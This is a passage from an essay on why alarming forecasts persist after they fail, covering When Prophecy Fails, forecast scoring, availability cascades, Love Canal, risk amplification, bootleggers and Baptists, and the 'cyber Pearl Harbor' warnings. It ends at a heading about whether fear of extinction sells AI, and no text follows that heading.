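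Ehrlich kept a high reputation as a scientist after a spectacular public error, but his career is not evidence of how often that happens. People discuss him because he stayed famous, and forecasters whose mistakes ended their careers are harder to find.

### The flood that did not come

The best-known explanation of why believers persist comes from a study of a religious group. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago, announced that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Three psychologists, Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

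The saucers never arrived. The next morning Martin received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the psychologists' book, reported that members who had shunned publicity now telephoned newspapers and sought converts. Festinger explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people are uncomfortable when a belief clashes with what they can see. If they have given up too much for the belief to abandon it, they may ease the discomfort by persuading others to share it.

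The story that led many writers to conclude that a failed prophecy strengthens faith is largely false, according to Thomas Kelly's *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025). Kelly tested it against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and the flying-saucer magazines of the time. Martin's group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. Her chief disciple, the physician Charles Laughead, had published the prophecy in a magazine and announced a book of her teachings, and the researchers' own notes describe members working hard to win over teenage visitors. The rise in missionary effort after the failure was therefore mostly an illusion, created by playing down the earlier effort.

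The researchers had also helped to produce what they observed. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry", and he encouraged them. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. He came back a little later and declared that his doubts were gone. Martin wrote the message announcing that the world had been spared the flood only after he said this.

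Belief in that message soon faded. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she had not really expected a spaceship to pick her up physically, and the group broke up. She went on to teach a new circle of followers, but the 24 volumes of teachings they later compiled neither describe nor defend the prophecy. Laughead and his wife Lillian both kept writing or speaking about aliens, but neither tried to revive the prediction. Kelly found no record that either of them formally recanted.

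Kelly's critics accept much of this but dispute the conclusions he draws from it. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, says in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly's study pays too little attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly had already argued that, by the psychologists' own standard, only belief in the particular prophecy counts. Christians who expected the Second Coming in 1844, he argues, could likewise give up the date and remain Christians.

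That is a fair historical reply, but Gulyas's point is more useful for technology forecasting. Martin stopped believing in the predicted flood but still trusted the source that had predicted it. Tetlock's experts similarly accepted that an event had not happened but still trusted the theory that had led them to expect it.

Eddie Harmon-Jones, a psychologist who studies dissonance, defends the theory in *Cognitive dissonance and journalism*. He notes that the 1956 book never claimed that belief always grows after a failure or that the effect lasts forever. It set five conditions, including deep conviction, commitment that required sacrifice, and the support of fellow believers, and thousands of later experiments have supported the wider theory. This defence supports the theory better than it supports the book, because, as Kelly points out, the psychologists did say that Martin and the Laugheads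 kept a firm and lasting faith. In 2024, a large replication across many laboratories also failed to find one of the theory's classic effects, that people change their attitudes more when they feel they chose to argue against them.

A narrower objection to *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* came from a reader on the forum LessWrong, who saw good evidence that the researchers had interfered but little for Kelly's further allegation that they knew their main claims were false. The reader also observed that if Kelly is right, Festinger's team made a bold prediction, saw it fail and then campaigned successfully to spread it, so the psychologists fit the theory better than the saucer group did.

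### Do failed prophecies destroy movements?

One group near Chicago could be unusual either way. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, reviewed the published case studies and found that groups most often ended after a failed prophecy. Earlier reviews had concluded that most groups survive. Kelly argues that these reviews suffered from survivorship bias, because a sect that still exists is much easier to study than one that has disbanded. Some of their examples were also wrong. One review listed five groups as survivors, but two had broken up at once, a third had lost many members, and nobody could verify what happened to a fourth.

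Some religious groups have survived repeated failed predictions. The Jehovah's Witnesses have continued after several predicted dates for the end of the world passed, although studies found that the failures hurt their recruitment. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) describes a Baha'i sect whose members entered fallout shelters on 29 April 1980, expecting a third of humanity to die in the first hour. The sect still existed fifteen years later, despite a series of failed predictions.

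Kelly found that groups did better when they based their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when they relied on one person's revelations. If an interpretation proves wrong, people can still trust the text. Something similar may protect scientific forecasters. When the famines Ehrlich predicted did not occur, ecology was still a respected science and he was still a good ecologist. This is only an analogy, since nobody has directly compared religious and scientific forecasters.

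### How one catastrophe replaces another

If failure tends to break up small groups of believers, commitment to a prophecy cannot be the main reason that public alarm survives. Martin's follower Laughead lost his job over the predicted flood, but someone who read *The Population Bomb* in 1970 and worried for a while had staked almost nothing on it, and so had no need to defend the book or renounce it.

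Ben Landau-Taylor argues in a Palladium essay on the lifecycle of an apocalypse that audiences lose interest when a predicted catastrophe fails to arrive, which he estimates takes twenty or thirty years. Nobody announces that the danger has passed, and another catastrophe takes its place. In the 1950s people feared that fallout from specially designed "cobalt bombs" would make the whole planet lethal. That fear faded, and in the 1980s people began to fear nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block out the sun and cause worldwide famine. Ehrlich was one of the theory's leading advocates, so he could address the public about a new danger while his old forecast was going out of date.

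Landau-Taylor also describes a division of labour that protects everyone involved. Scholars say that a disaster is possible under certain conditions. Activists, journalists and novelists then drop the conditions and portray the disaster as vivid and imminent. When it does not come, the scholars can truthfully say that they never set a date, and few people expected precision from the novelists. He thinks the public is still partly justified in blaming the scholars, because they are usually happy to lend their authority to the popular version.

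A single institution can warn of successive catastrophes. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created its Doomsday Clock in 1947 to publicise the danger of nuclear war, and set the hands at seven minutes to midnight. In 2007 it began to consider climate change too when setting the clock. The clock gives no date for a catastrophe, so no predicted date has passed without one.

The theory of replacement has weaknesses. Landau-Taylor offers no data for his figure of twenty or thirty years, and he chose his sequence of fears with hindsight. Fears also fade for good reasons. By his own account, fear of industrial pollution declined after wealthy countries required factories to clean up their waste, and fear of nuclear winter declined largely because the Cold War ended. New fears can also be justified. Global warming followed pollution on his list, and temperature measurements have since confirmed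 the warming, though not the wilder claims that the Earth will be uninhabitable. Replacement explains why audiences rarely call forecasters to account for an old prediction, but it can't be used to judge whether the new one is true.

### Keeping score

Tetlock proposes publishing forecasters' records so that audiences can see when they are giving up accuracy for entertainment. This works only if each forecast has a deadline, a probability and a definition of the event that opponents would accept. A conditional warning should also include a statement of what should happen in the next few years if its reasoning is sound.

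The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that the best political experts had given Hillary Clinton about a 70 per cent chance of winning the 2016 presidential election, while the most overconfident had gone as high as 98. Clinton lost, so the cautious forecast scored 0.49 and the bold one 0.96. Had she won, the scores would have been 0.09 and almost zero. Going from 70 to 98 per cent could therefore improve a forecaster's score by at most 0.09 but worsen it by 0.47. On television nearly the opposite is true, because a bold forecast can gain a forecaster a lot if it is right and lose them little if it is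 wrong.

The evidence that scoring improves forecasters is fairly good. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), by Welton Chang and colleagues, found that about an hour of training in probability made participants in a government-funded forecasting tournament 6 to 11 per cent more accurate than an untrained group. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes reported in 2019 that taking part in such tournaments also made people's political attitudes somewhat more moderate. But these participants had volunteered to have their forecasts scored, and people who make their living from bold predictions have less reason to join. The 2022 tournament on existential risk also barely changed its participants' estimates, even with money at stake.

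The timing of accountability seems to affect how people respond to it. In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger told people they would have to justify their opinions to someone whose views they did not know. People who learned this before committing themselves thought in a more complex and self-critical way, while those who had already stated a position put their effort into defending it. Confronting forecasters with old failures may therefore produce more belief-system defences, and agreeing on the test in advance may produce better forecasts.

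Asking people to imagine the future in more detail can make their forecasts worse. Tetlock had some experts split the question of whether Canada would break up into many separate scenarios, with different election results, referendums and economic conditions. The probabilities should have added up to 1, but the totals averaged 1.58 overall and 2.09 among the foxes, because each scenario seemed plausible once somebody had spelled it out. When the experts then adjusted their figures to add up to 1, the foxes were no more accurate than the hedgehogs.

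*Long range subjective probability* proposes that rival schools of thought negotiate bets on questions they disagree on, and agree beforehand how much each result should change their minds. Negotiating the bets may be the hardest part. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on fifteen environmental and social trends, but Simon declined because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy.

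## Why do alarms spread further than corrections?

Belief-system defences explain why forecasters keep their theories, but most people who worry about a technology have never made a forecast. They hear about the danger from journalists, neighbours and officials. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how worry can grow as it passes from person to person, even with little evidence behind it.

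### How an availability cascade works

In an availability cascade, talk about a danger makes it seem more likely, which leads people to talk about it more. The cascade usually begins with a memorable event. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This shortcut often works, but it depends on which examples people hear about. Collisions with deer killed about 100 Americans in 1996, yet the press covered toxic waste far more, and many people thought of deer as harmless.

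People who know little about a danger infer it from other people's worry. Kuran and Sunstein call this an informational cascade, and economists have a simple model of it. Suppose a waste dump is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each resident sees one private clue, which is right two times in three, and the residents announce their conclusions in turn. If the first two both say that the dump is dangerous, the third should agree even after seeing a reassuring clue, because two clues outweigh one. Everyone after that should agree for the same reason, so their statements add no information. When the dump is safe, a large group will wrongly settle on "dangerous" one time in five, assuming residents follow their own clue whenever the evidence is evenly balanced. Pooling all their clues would almost always give the right answer.

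A belief that rests on two clues should be easy to overturn. One trusted expert with better evidence might be enough to change it, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that such beliefs can be fragile. So this part of the theory cannot explain why people stay alarmed after a correction.

Kuran and Sunstein argue that people also protect their reputations. Anyone who doubts a danger to children risks looking callous and has to justify the doubt at length, while nobody asks alarmed people to justify their fear. Some doubters therefore keep quiet or exaggerate their concern, and others mistake this for agreement. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people misjudged the length of a line about a third of the time when everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, and much less often when one other person dissented. Outside a laboratory, this is the hardest part of the explanation to confirm,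 because it depends on what people privately believed. Kuran and Sunstein say that officials plainly hid their doubts in some of the cases they describe, but they give few private statements to compare with the public ones.

Campaigners can exploit both processes, and Kuran and Sunstein call those who do "availability entrepreneurs". In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, estimated that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in every 4,200 exposed preschool children. It planned its publicity so that people would hear the story repeatedly from many outlets and it would "achieve a life of its own". The television programme *60 Minutes* showed an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Shops and schools had already removed apples by the time the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced its own estimate of one in 111,000,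 which it later lowered to one in 250,000.

Kuran and Sunstein think most campaigners believe their own warnings. They also note that companies use the same methods as campaigners, for example publicising a few enormous damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits.

### Love Canal

Their most detailed case is Love Canal, an abandoned trench in Niagara Falls, New York, where the Hooker Chemical Company dumped about 21,800 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. Hooker covered the waste with soil and sold the land to the school board for a dollar. The city gained a school and a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses. After unusually heavy rain in the mid-1970s, the canal overflowed, and local newspapers reported burned children, foul smells and black sludge.

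Lois Gibbs, a housewife who lived nearby, read these reports in June 1978. She took a petition door to door, became president of the homeowners' association and urged residents to tell doctors about every possible symptom, even a few extra pimples. The health department handed out test figures without explaining them, which reassured nobody. In August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and recommended that pregnant women and children under two leave temporarily. The other residents asked why it was safe for them to stay. The governor, who was seeking re-election, soon agreed to move 239 families.

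Corrections had little effect at Love Canal. A study for the Justice Department found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents, and *The New York Times* reported it on its front page in May 1980, before EPA scientists had reviewed it. The study had no control group, and a better-designed one later found no excess chromosome damage. A panel of experts appointed by the governor endorsed none of the reports of serious illness. But residents held two EPA officials hostage that May, and President Carter quickly ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up abandoned waste sites. The EPA had been drafting such a law before the scare, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage.

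They conclude that nobody has proved that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", ever posed a significant risk. Much of their account comes from Wildavsky's *But Is It True?*, whose list of false alarms Hansen and Tickner found unreliable.

### What later studies found

In 1978, investigators found industrial chemicals in the basement air of homes beside Love Canal. The people who lived closest also had higher levels of two of those chemicals in blood samples from the time, according to *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents* (Austin and colleagues, 2011).

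In 1996 New York's health department began to trace what had happened to the residents. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) followed 6,181 people, and the same team's *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (2009) followed 5,052 of them. The table gives the number of deaths or cancers between the late 1970s and 1996, divided by the number expected from rates in New York State outside New York City. A ratio above 1 means more deaths or cancers than expected, but chance could explain the difference if the 95 per cent range includes 1.

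| Outcome | Ratio | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths | 1.04 | 0.96–1.12 |
| Deaths from heart attack | 1.39 | 1.16–1.66 |
| Deaths from injury, including suicide | 1.41 | 1.08–1.81 |
| All cancers | 0.95 | 0.83–1.05 |
| Bladder cancer | 1.44 | 0.91–2.16 |
| Kidney cancer | 1.48 | 0.76–2.58 |

The excess of heart attacks disappeared when the researchers compared the residents with the rest of Niagara County, so something about the region may explain it. The excess of injuries remained, and the researchers could not say whether chemicals, stress or chance had caused it.

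The clearest sign of harm is that babies born at Love Canal before the relocation were premature significantly more often than babies elsewhere in the state, which Austin and colleagues found in a study of 1,799 births. Boys born to former residents between 1983 and 1996 had more birth defects than expected, but that difference could be due to chance.

Campaigners on each side have overstated these results. The Center for Health, Environment and Justice, which Gibbs founded, called the state's research a deliberate failure in *The Final White Wash at Love Canal*, yet cited it as finding "serious adverse health effects", including kidney and bladder cancer. The libertarian magazine Reason reported in *Love Canal, Three Decades Later* that the rate of premature births was statistically indistinguishable from the state's overall rate, but that is not true of births before relocation.

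The studies could also have missed some harm. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, points out that nobody measured the residents' exposure before 1978 and that many were still young when the follow-up ended. They had also moved away, so their later health is a poor guide to what would have happened if they had stayed. Love Canal was a real hazard that probably harmed some pregnancies. The evidence supports neither the image of a neighbourhood full of cancer nor Kuran and Sunstein's doubt that there was any contamination.

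### The social amplification of risk

An older theory addresses the same puzzle but puts less weight on what people hide. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares society to a stereo receiver that strengthens some signals and weakens others. Scientists, journalists, agencies, campaign groups and friends act as "amplification stations". Each selects part of the information it receives, interprets it and passes on a changed version. Worry tends to grow when coverage is heavy, experts disagree, or the story is dramatic or evokes powerful images, such as mushroom clouds.

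The selection of which risks to publicize can begin with scientists. In 1984, when Americans were anxious about contaminated food and water, the EPA focused on those two sources of the pesticide ethylene dibromide. It knew that leaded petrol also released a significant amount into the air, but the public heard mainly about food and water.

People also react to what an event seems to reveal about the future. A train crash that kills many people may cause little alarm, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or a gene-splicing laboratory can cause much more, because it suggests that nobody is in control. The effects then spread beyond the event itself. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of a contaminated soft cheese, French producers of the same cheese expected to benefit, but worldwide consumption fell by more than a quarter and the French producers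 lost sales too. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest phases of operation.

The two theories overlap, but they differ on the effect of open disagreement among experts. In an availability cascade, open dissent should slow the alarm, because it gives other doubters information and shows them that they are not alone. Kasperson and colleagues expect a public dispute to increase concern about a risk that people already fear, because the dispute suggests that experts do not understand the risk. A government that responds to a scare by publicising the views of sceptical scientists could therefore reduce alarm or increase it, depending on which theory is right.

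Only the cascade theory predicts a gap between public and private opinion, so an anonymous survey should find less alarm than a public meeting. It also implies that accidents of timing can lead similar communities to opposite beliefs. Sunstein's *Precautions against What?* (2005) uses cascades to help explain why nations fear different risks. Amplification theory makes predictions about the type of hazard and about bystanders such as the French cheesemakers. It predicts that a minor fault in an unfamiliar technology would cause more alarm than a serious one in a familiar technology, even if everyone spoke honestly. Kasperson and colleagues called their work a framework and left open whether it would ever predict particular controversies. Because it allows for both strengthening and weakening at every station, it can describe almost any outcome afterwards.

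### Headlines and whispers

Some steps in these theories are easier to test than the theories as a whole. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) used an archive of experiments by Upworthy, a website known for its clickable headlines. Upworthy showed different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors and counted the clicks. Of the 22,743 trials in the archive, the researchers analysed the 12,448 that compared at least two headlines. Visitors had seen these headlines more than 205 million times.

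In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent, and each positive word lowered it by about 1 per cent. The average click rate was 1.39 per cent, so one more negative word meant about three more clicks for every 10,000 views. The gain is small for one headline, but it could influence editors who choose thousands of them. Other features of the wording mattered more. Four headlines for a story about a child's reaction to cartoons each contained one negative word, yet their click rates ranged from 0.66 to 1.10 per cent.

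Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, which does not fit the idea that fear sells. Robertson and colleagues had predicted an increase. Sad words increased clicks, and angry words had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public and clicking is private. This would fit the idea that reputation helps to spread alarm, but their data did not include shares.

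Experiments in which people pass a message along a chain come closer to testing whether alarms outlast corrections. In 2015 Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had chains of ten people pass on information about the benefits and harms of an antibacterial chemical. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and people reshaped them to fit what they already believed. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave the first person in each chain a balanced account of either a frightening subject or a less frightening one. The messages became more negative as they travelled, especially for the frightening subject. Some participants further along also received the original balanced account, but it did not reduce the bias. This is the most direct evidence that a correction can fail even when it reaches people, although the participants were strangers in a laboratory, with no trusted experts to consult and no time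 to check the claims.

### Starting again with each technology

Corrections also fail to carry over from one technology to the next. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), the psychologist Amy Orben describes how a new technology becomes popular and people worry about its effects, usually on children. Politicians turn to scientists, who have no general theory to apply and so start again with basic questions, such as how many hours children spend using it. By the time the scientists have good evidence, the public has moved on to a newer technology and the cycle restarts.

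Orben's early example is a 1941 study of radio and film crime dramas, in which the American physician Mary Preston reported that more than half the children she studied were severely addicted to them. Later researchers asked much the same questions about television, video games and social media. Evidence that radio was harmless could not reassure parents about television, because nobody had worked out which features of a medium would make it harmful. Orben recommends faster research with better theories, since any of these technologies might do harm and slow research would detect it too late. Her cases concern everyday media, and the cycle fits nuclear power less well because reactors have stayed in use long enough for evidence to accumulate.

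The economist Anthony Downs thought that public concern about most problems soon fades without any correction. In a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*, he described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and interest groups care about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people are confident that they can solve the problem quickly. Next they realise how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from what causes the problem. They then become discouraged or bored, and finally another issue takes over. Downs expected this to happen mainly with problems that do not directly affect most people every day.

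He also explained that the agencies and programmes governments set up during the enthusiastic stage usually continue after the public has lost interest. After Love Canal, for example, Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the Superfund programme by 1994. But public concern about hazardous waste also lasted longer than the cycle suggests. In an EPA study published in 1987, nine years after the first emergency, Americans still ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems. The programme may have sustained this concern by giving journalists new sites to report on. Or people may have stopped thinking about waste sites and remembered them only when a pollster asked.

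People whose job is to reduce a danger may also find it hard to tell when they have succeeded. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. At first, half the dots came from the blue end. For some participants that share gradually fell to 6 per cent, and they began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. In other experiments, people began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical ones became rare. Warning people about the effect did not prevent it, nor did paying them to resist it, in the experiments that tried this.

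A safety agency might similarly start to treat minor hazards as serious once it had dealt with the worst ones. Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, suggested in Medical Xpress (2018) that institutions may need safeguards against this. But widening a definition is sometimes justified. A hospital with fewer emergencies can reasonably give more attention to minor injuries, as long as it doesn't report them as emergencies.

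The effect can also reverse. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people spot cancerous blood cells, notes that observers usually become less willing to report a target when it is rare. Which effect appears can depend on whether observers are told after each judgement if they were right. Regulators seldom get such prompt feedback, especially about a product they have banned. Their situation therefore looks more like that of the people judging dots, though nobody has shown that agencies behave the same way.

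### True alarms spread this way too

These theories can seem to assume that an alarm is excessive. Kuran and Sunstein ask what explains "mass scares about minor risks", and they chose cases where they thought the evidence was weak. Orben's title calls the reactions panics. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen calls Kuran and Sunstein's theory the most important idea he has come across in twenty years. He introduces it with H.L. Mencken's remark that politicians alarm the public with hobgoblins, "most of them imaginary".

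The mechanisms make no such assumption. Kuran and Sunstein count the struggle for black civil rights and the fall of communism as cascades, and say that availability campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems. They also say the same process can suppress concern about a grave danger and lead to many deaths. Kasperson and colleagues give smoking and indoor radon as examples of risks that society plays down. They also deny that there is a "true" risk for the public to distort. That makes it difficult to call any reaction excessive, though they rely on technical estimates whenever they describe a risk as minor. Their list of events likely to cause great alarm includes the correct report that chlorofluorocarbons were depleting the ozone layer.

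So a cascade is weak evidence either way about whether a warning is true. Mazur found that heavily promoted health warnings proved true about as often as the rest. In the model of the waste dump, residents end up alarmed 80 per cent of the time if the dump is dangerous and 20 per cent of the time if it is safe. Their alarm therefore multiplies the odds of danger by four, the same as two clues would, even if thousands of people share it. Hidden doubts would weaken this evidence further. The sensible response is to ignore the size of the crowd and examine what the first few people knew. At Love Canal, that included the presence of industrial chemicals in samples of basement air.

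## Who gains from keeping a catastrophe on the agenda, and who gains from dismissing it?

Kuran and Sunstein thought that most people who campaign about a danger believe in it. But a sincere campaigner can have allies who care only about the money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the American economist Bruce Yandle described how such alliances produce regulation.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

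The name comes from laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. Regulators were content too, since such laws are easy to administer. Yandle had reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s and expected companies to oppose the costly ones, but some were afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of those rules.

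Sixteen years later, Yandle argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that lasting social regulation needs both groups. The moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the companies spend some of their expected profits on getting the rule passed. The campaigners then watch for violations so the companies don't have to.

Almost every rule benefits somebody, so it is easy to find a bootlegger after the fact. Yandle writes that once people know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be "everywhere", and Dudley's *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) calls the phenomenon universal. A theory that fits every rule explains very little. The details of a rule are better evidence. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, which would hurt their trade. An investigator should therefore look for a company that lobbied for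 the detail it profits from and opposed another rule that would have served the campaigners' aim just as well.

Yandle's best example is the American Clean Air Act of 1977. It required every new coal-fired power plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. A limit on emissions would have let plants switch to cleaner coal from the western states. The scrubber rule protected the eastern mines, whose coal was dirtier. Eastern coal interests and most environmental groups both welcomed it. Yandle also sees a clue to who gains when a rule prescribes a technology instead of a result, or exempts existing plants.

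Yandle's example of the northern spotted owl is weaker. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations closed more than five million acres of federal forest to protect the bird, and timber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on only 320,000 acres, and its quarterly profit rose 81 per cent in a year. Yandle reports that the company paid biologists to look for owl habitat on land it did not own. That is suggestive, but he cites no evidence that Weyerhaeuser lobbied for the closures, and it could have profited from them without having helped bring them about.

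### The electronic Pearl Harbor

For more than thirty years, Americans have warned of an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would black out cities and kill people. Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, used the phrase when testifying to Congress in 1991, and the Journal of Information Warfare's *Winn Schwartau* credits him with it. An employee of SAIC, a large defence contractor, predicted the same thing at a conference in 1995, saying that an attacker would need only a PC, a modem, some skill and a lot of patience, according to Elon University's collection of old forecasts about the internet. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* records that the director of the CIA took up the phrase in 1996. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, a congressman warned of a "cyber-equivalent", and Route Fifty's *Did you hear* (2005)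 joked that the old phrase could now be retired.

Early figures on hacking were unreliable. *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 1998) traced a widely repeated claim that hackers had broken into Pentagon computers 250,000 times in 1995. The Pentagon had received about 500 reports, and an official agency multiplied that number by 500 because it assumed that people reported only one intrusion in 500. As with the bombing forecasts of the 1930s, people kept quoting the result and forgot the assumption behind it. The same article notes that a 1997 report to the Pentagon urged the government to spend $580 million at once on computer security research, and that one of the report's main authors was an executive vice president of SAIC.

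The best-known version came from Leon Panetta, then Secretary of Defense. *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (Panetta, 2012) described attackers derailing trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminating city water supplies and shutting down the power grid across much of the country. Panetta said this was a "pre-9/11 moment". The Pentagon was already spending more than $3 billion a year on cybersecurity, and he said it was increasing key investments despite tight budgets. He also wanted stronger powers for Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations on computer networks. He asked Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which would have set security standards for power plants and other vital services.

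Brito and Watkins had already called this kind of rhetoric "threat inflation" in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), meaning that elites create more concern about a threat than a disinterested analysis would justify. They compared it with the case for invading Iraq in 2003, when officials briefed newspapers anonymously and then cited the resulting articles as evidence. Their main target was *Cyber War* (2010), a bestseller by the former White House adviser Richard Clarke and Robert Knake. The book describes an attack that kills several thousand Americans and says a hostile state could carry it out in fifteen minutes. Most of its checkable evidence concerns attacks that flood websites with traffic, which the book itself calls primitive. It also blames hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil that three separate investigations attributed to soot on the insulators.

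Brito and Watkins also examined who stood to gain financially. Lockheed Martin, Boeing and other weapons makers had opened cybersecurity divisions as they prepared for defence cuts. Mike McConnell, a former head of the National Security Agency, was a vice president of Booz Allen Hamilton, a government contractor, when he warned in the *Washington Post* that America was losing a cyberwar. In 2008, communities in 18 states competed to host a military cyber headquarters. Bossier City in Louisiana began building an $11 million "cyber fortress" with a moat. Cyber Command eventually went to Fort Meade in Maryland, whose governor praised the "endless economic opportunity".

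Reason's *OMG! Cyber War! Cyber War! We're Doomed! (Or Not.)* describes this as a case of bootleggers and Baptists, which only partly fits because contractors gained from public spending, not from a rule that kept competitors out. When Congress considered binding standards, the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, fought them, and the Senate blocked the 2012 bill twice. President Obama then ordered officials to draw up voluntary standards. The alarm helped to secure budgets and a new command, which few companies opposed, but did not lead to binding rules that would have cost companies money.

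Brito and Watkins had interests of their own. They worked at the Mercatus Center, a university institute that favours deregulation and has received large donations from the Koch family's foundations. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, agreed that the topic deserved debate but rejected their conclusions. Brito and Watkins accepted that real threats existed, and they named Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as the kind of evidence the public should ask for. Anyone with the right skills could examine its code. In their view, Stuxnet showed that such weapons were possible but not how likely anyone was to use one against a power grid.

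Sean Lawson, a communication scholar, argued in 2011 that doom scenarios had pushed American policy towards military control, including Cyber Command and a proposed "kill switch" for the internet. He thought governments should focus instead on maintaining systems and helping them recover. In *Cyber Pearl Harbor*, Lawson and Middleton (2019) traced the title phrase from 1991 to 2016 and found that its meaning hardly changed. Government officials did the most to spread it, often without saying who would attack, and journalists repeated their claims uncritically.

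People had motives besides money for predicting catastrophe. *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes a man who wrote one of the first alarming reports. Asked later why he had predicted a catastrophic cyberattack when there was plainly no prospect of one, he said he had wanted to frighten people into acting. CSIS itself had published a report in 2008 that called cybersecurity a battle "we are losing".

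### The attacks that came

The real attacks did a great deal of damage, but mostly not the kind that officials had predicted.

| Year | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Estonian websites | Banks, newspapers and ministries disrupted |
| 2012 | Saudi Aramco, an oil company | More than 30,000 computers wiped |
| 2015 | Ukraine's power grid | 230,000 people without electricity for up to six hours |
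| 2016 | The US presidential election | Russian hackers stole and leaked e-mails |
| 2017 | Companies worldwide (NotPetya) | About $10 billion in damage |
| 2021 | Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier | Deliveries halted for several days |

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* notes that even a minor hurricane routinely cuts power to more people than the attack on Ukraine's grid did. Colonial Pipeline stopped selling fuel because it could not bill its customers, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. An article in a US Army journal nevertheless called the Colonial attack "Cybersecurity's Pearl Harbor Moment", as Rivero reports in *The threat of a cyber Pearl Harbor is a red herring*. The original prediction was of derailed trains and poisoned reservoirs, so counting this attack as its fulfilment makes the prediction much weaker. However, a London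 hospital trust found that delays caused by a 2024 cyberattack on its blood-testing service contributed to a patient's death.

Better defences may have prevented worse attacks, and governments may also have held back for fear of retaliation. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a useful test because a capable attacker had strong reasons to use cyberweapons. Those who had warned of cyberwar included a former head of the National Security Agency. Russian hackers did disable thousands of satellite modems on the first morning of the invasion, but seven weeks into the war The Markup published *The Cyberwar That Never Arrived* (2022). Johansmeyer observes in *Lights Out* (2025) that no state has ever used a cyberattack to cause a society-wide blackout and unrest.

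The predicted date of a major cyberattack also kept moving. The *New York Times* reporter Nicole Perlroth routinely asked insiders when it would come, and they always said "18 to 24 months". The Cato Institute's *Cyber Delusion* points out that she had by then been asking for well over 100 months. Lawson and Middleton add, in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019), that the fixation on power grids distracted the country when Russia interfered in the 2016 election. That is plausible, but easier to say with hindsight, and defending power stations does not prevent anyone from securing e-mail accounts.

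### Does fear of extinction sell AI?

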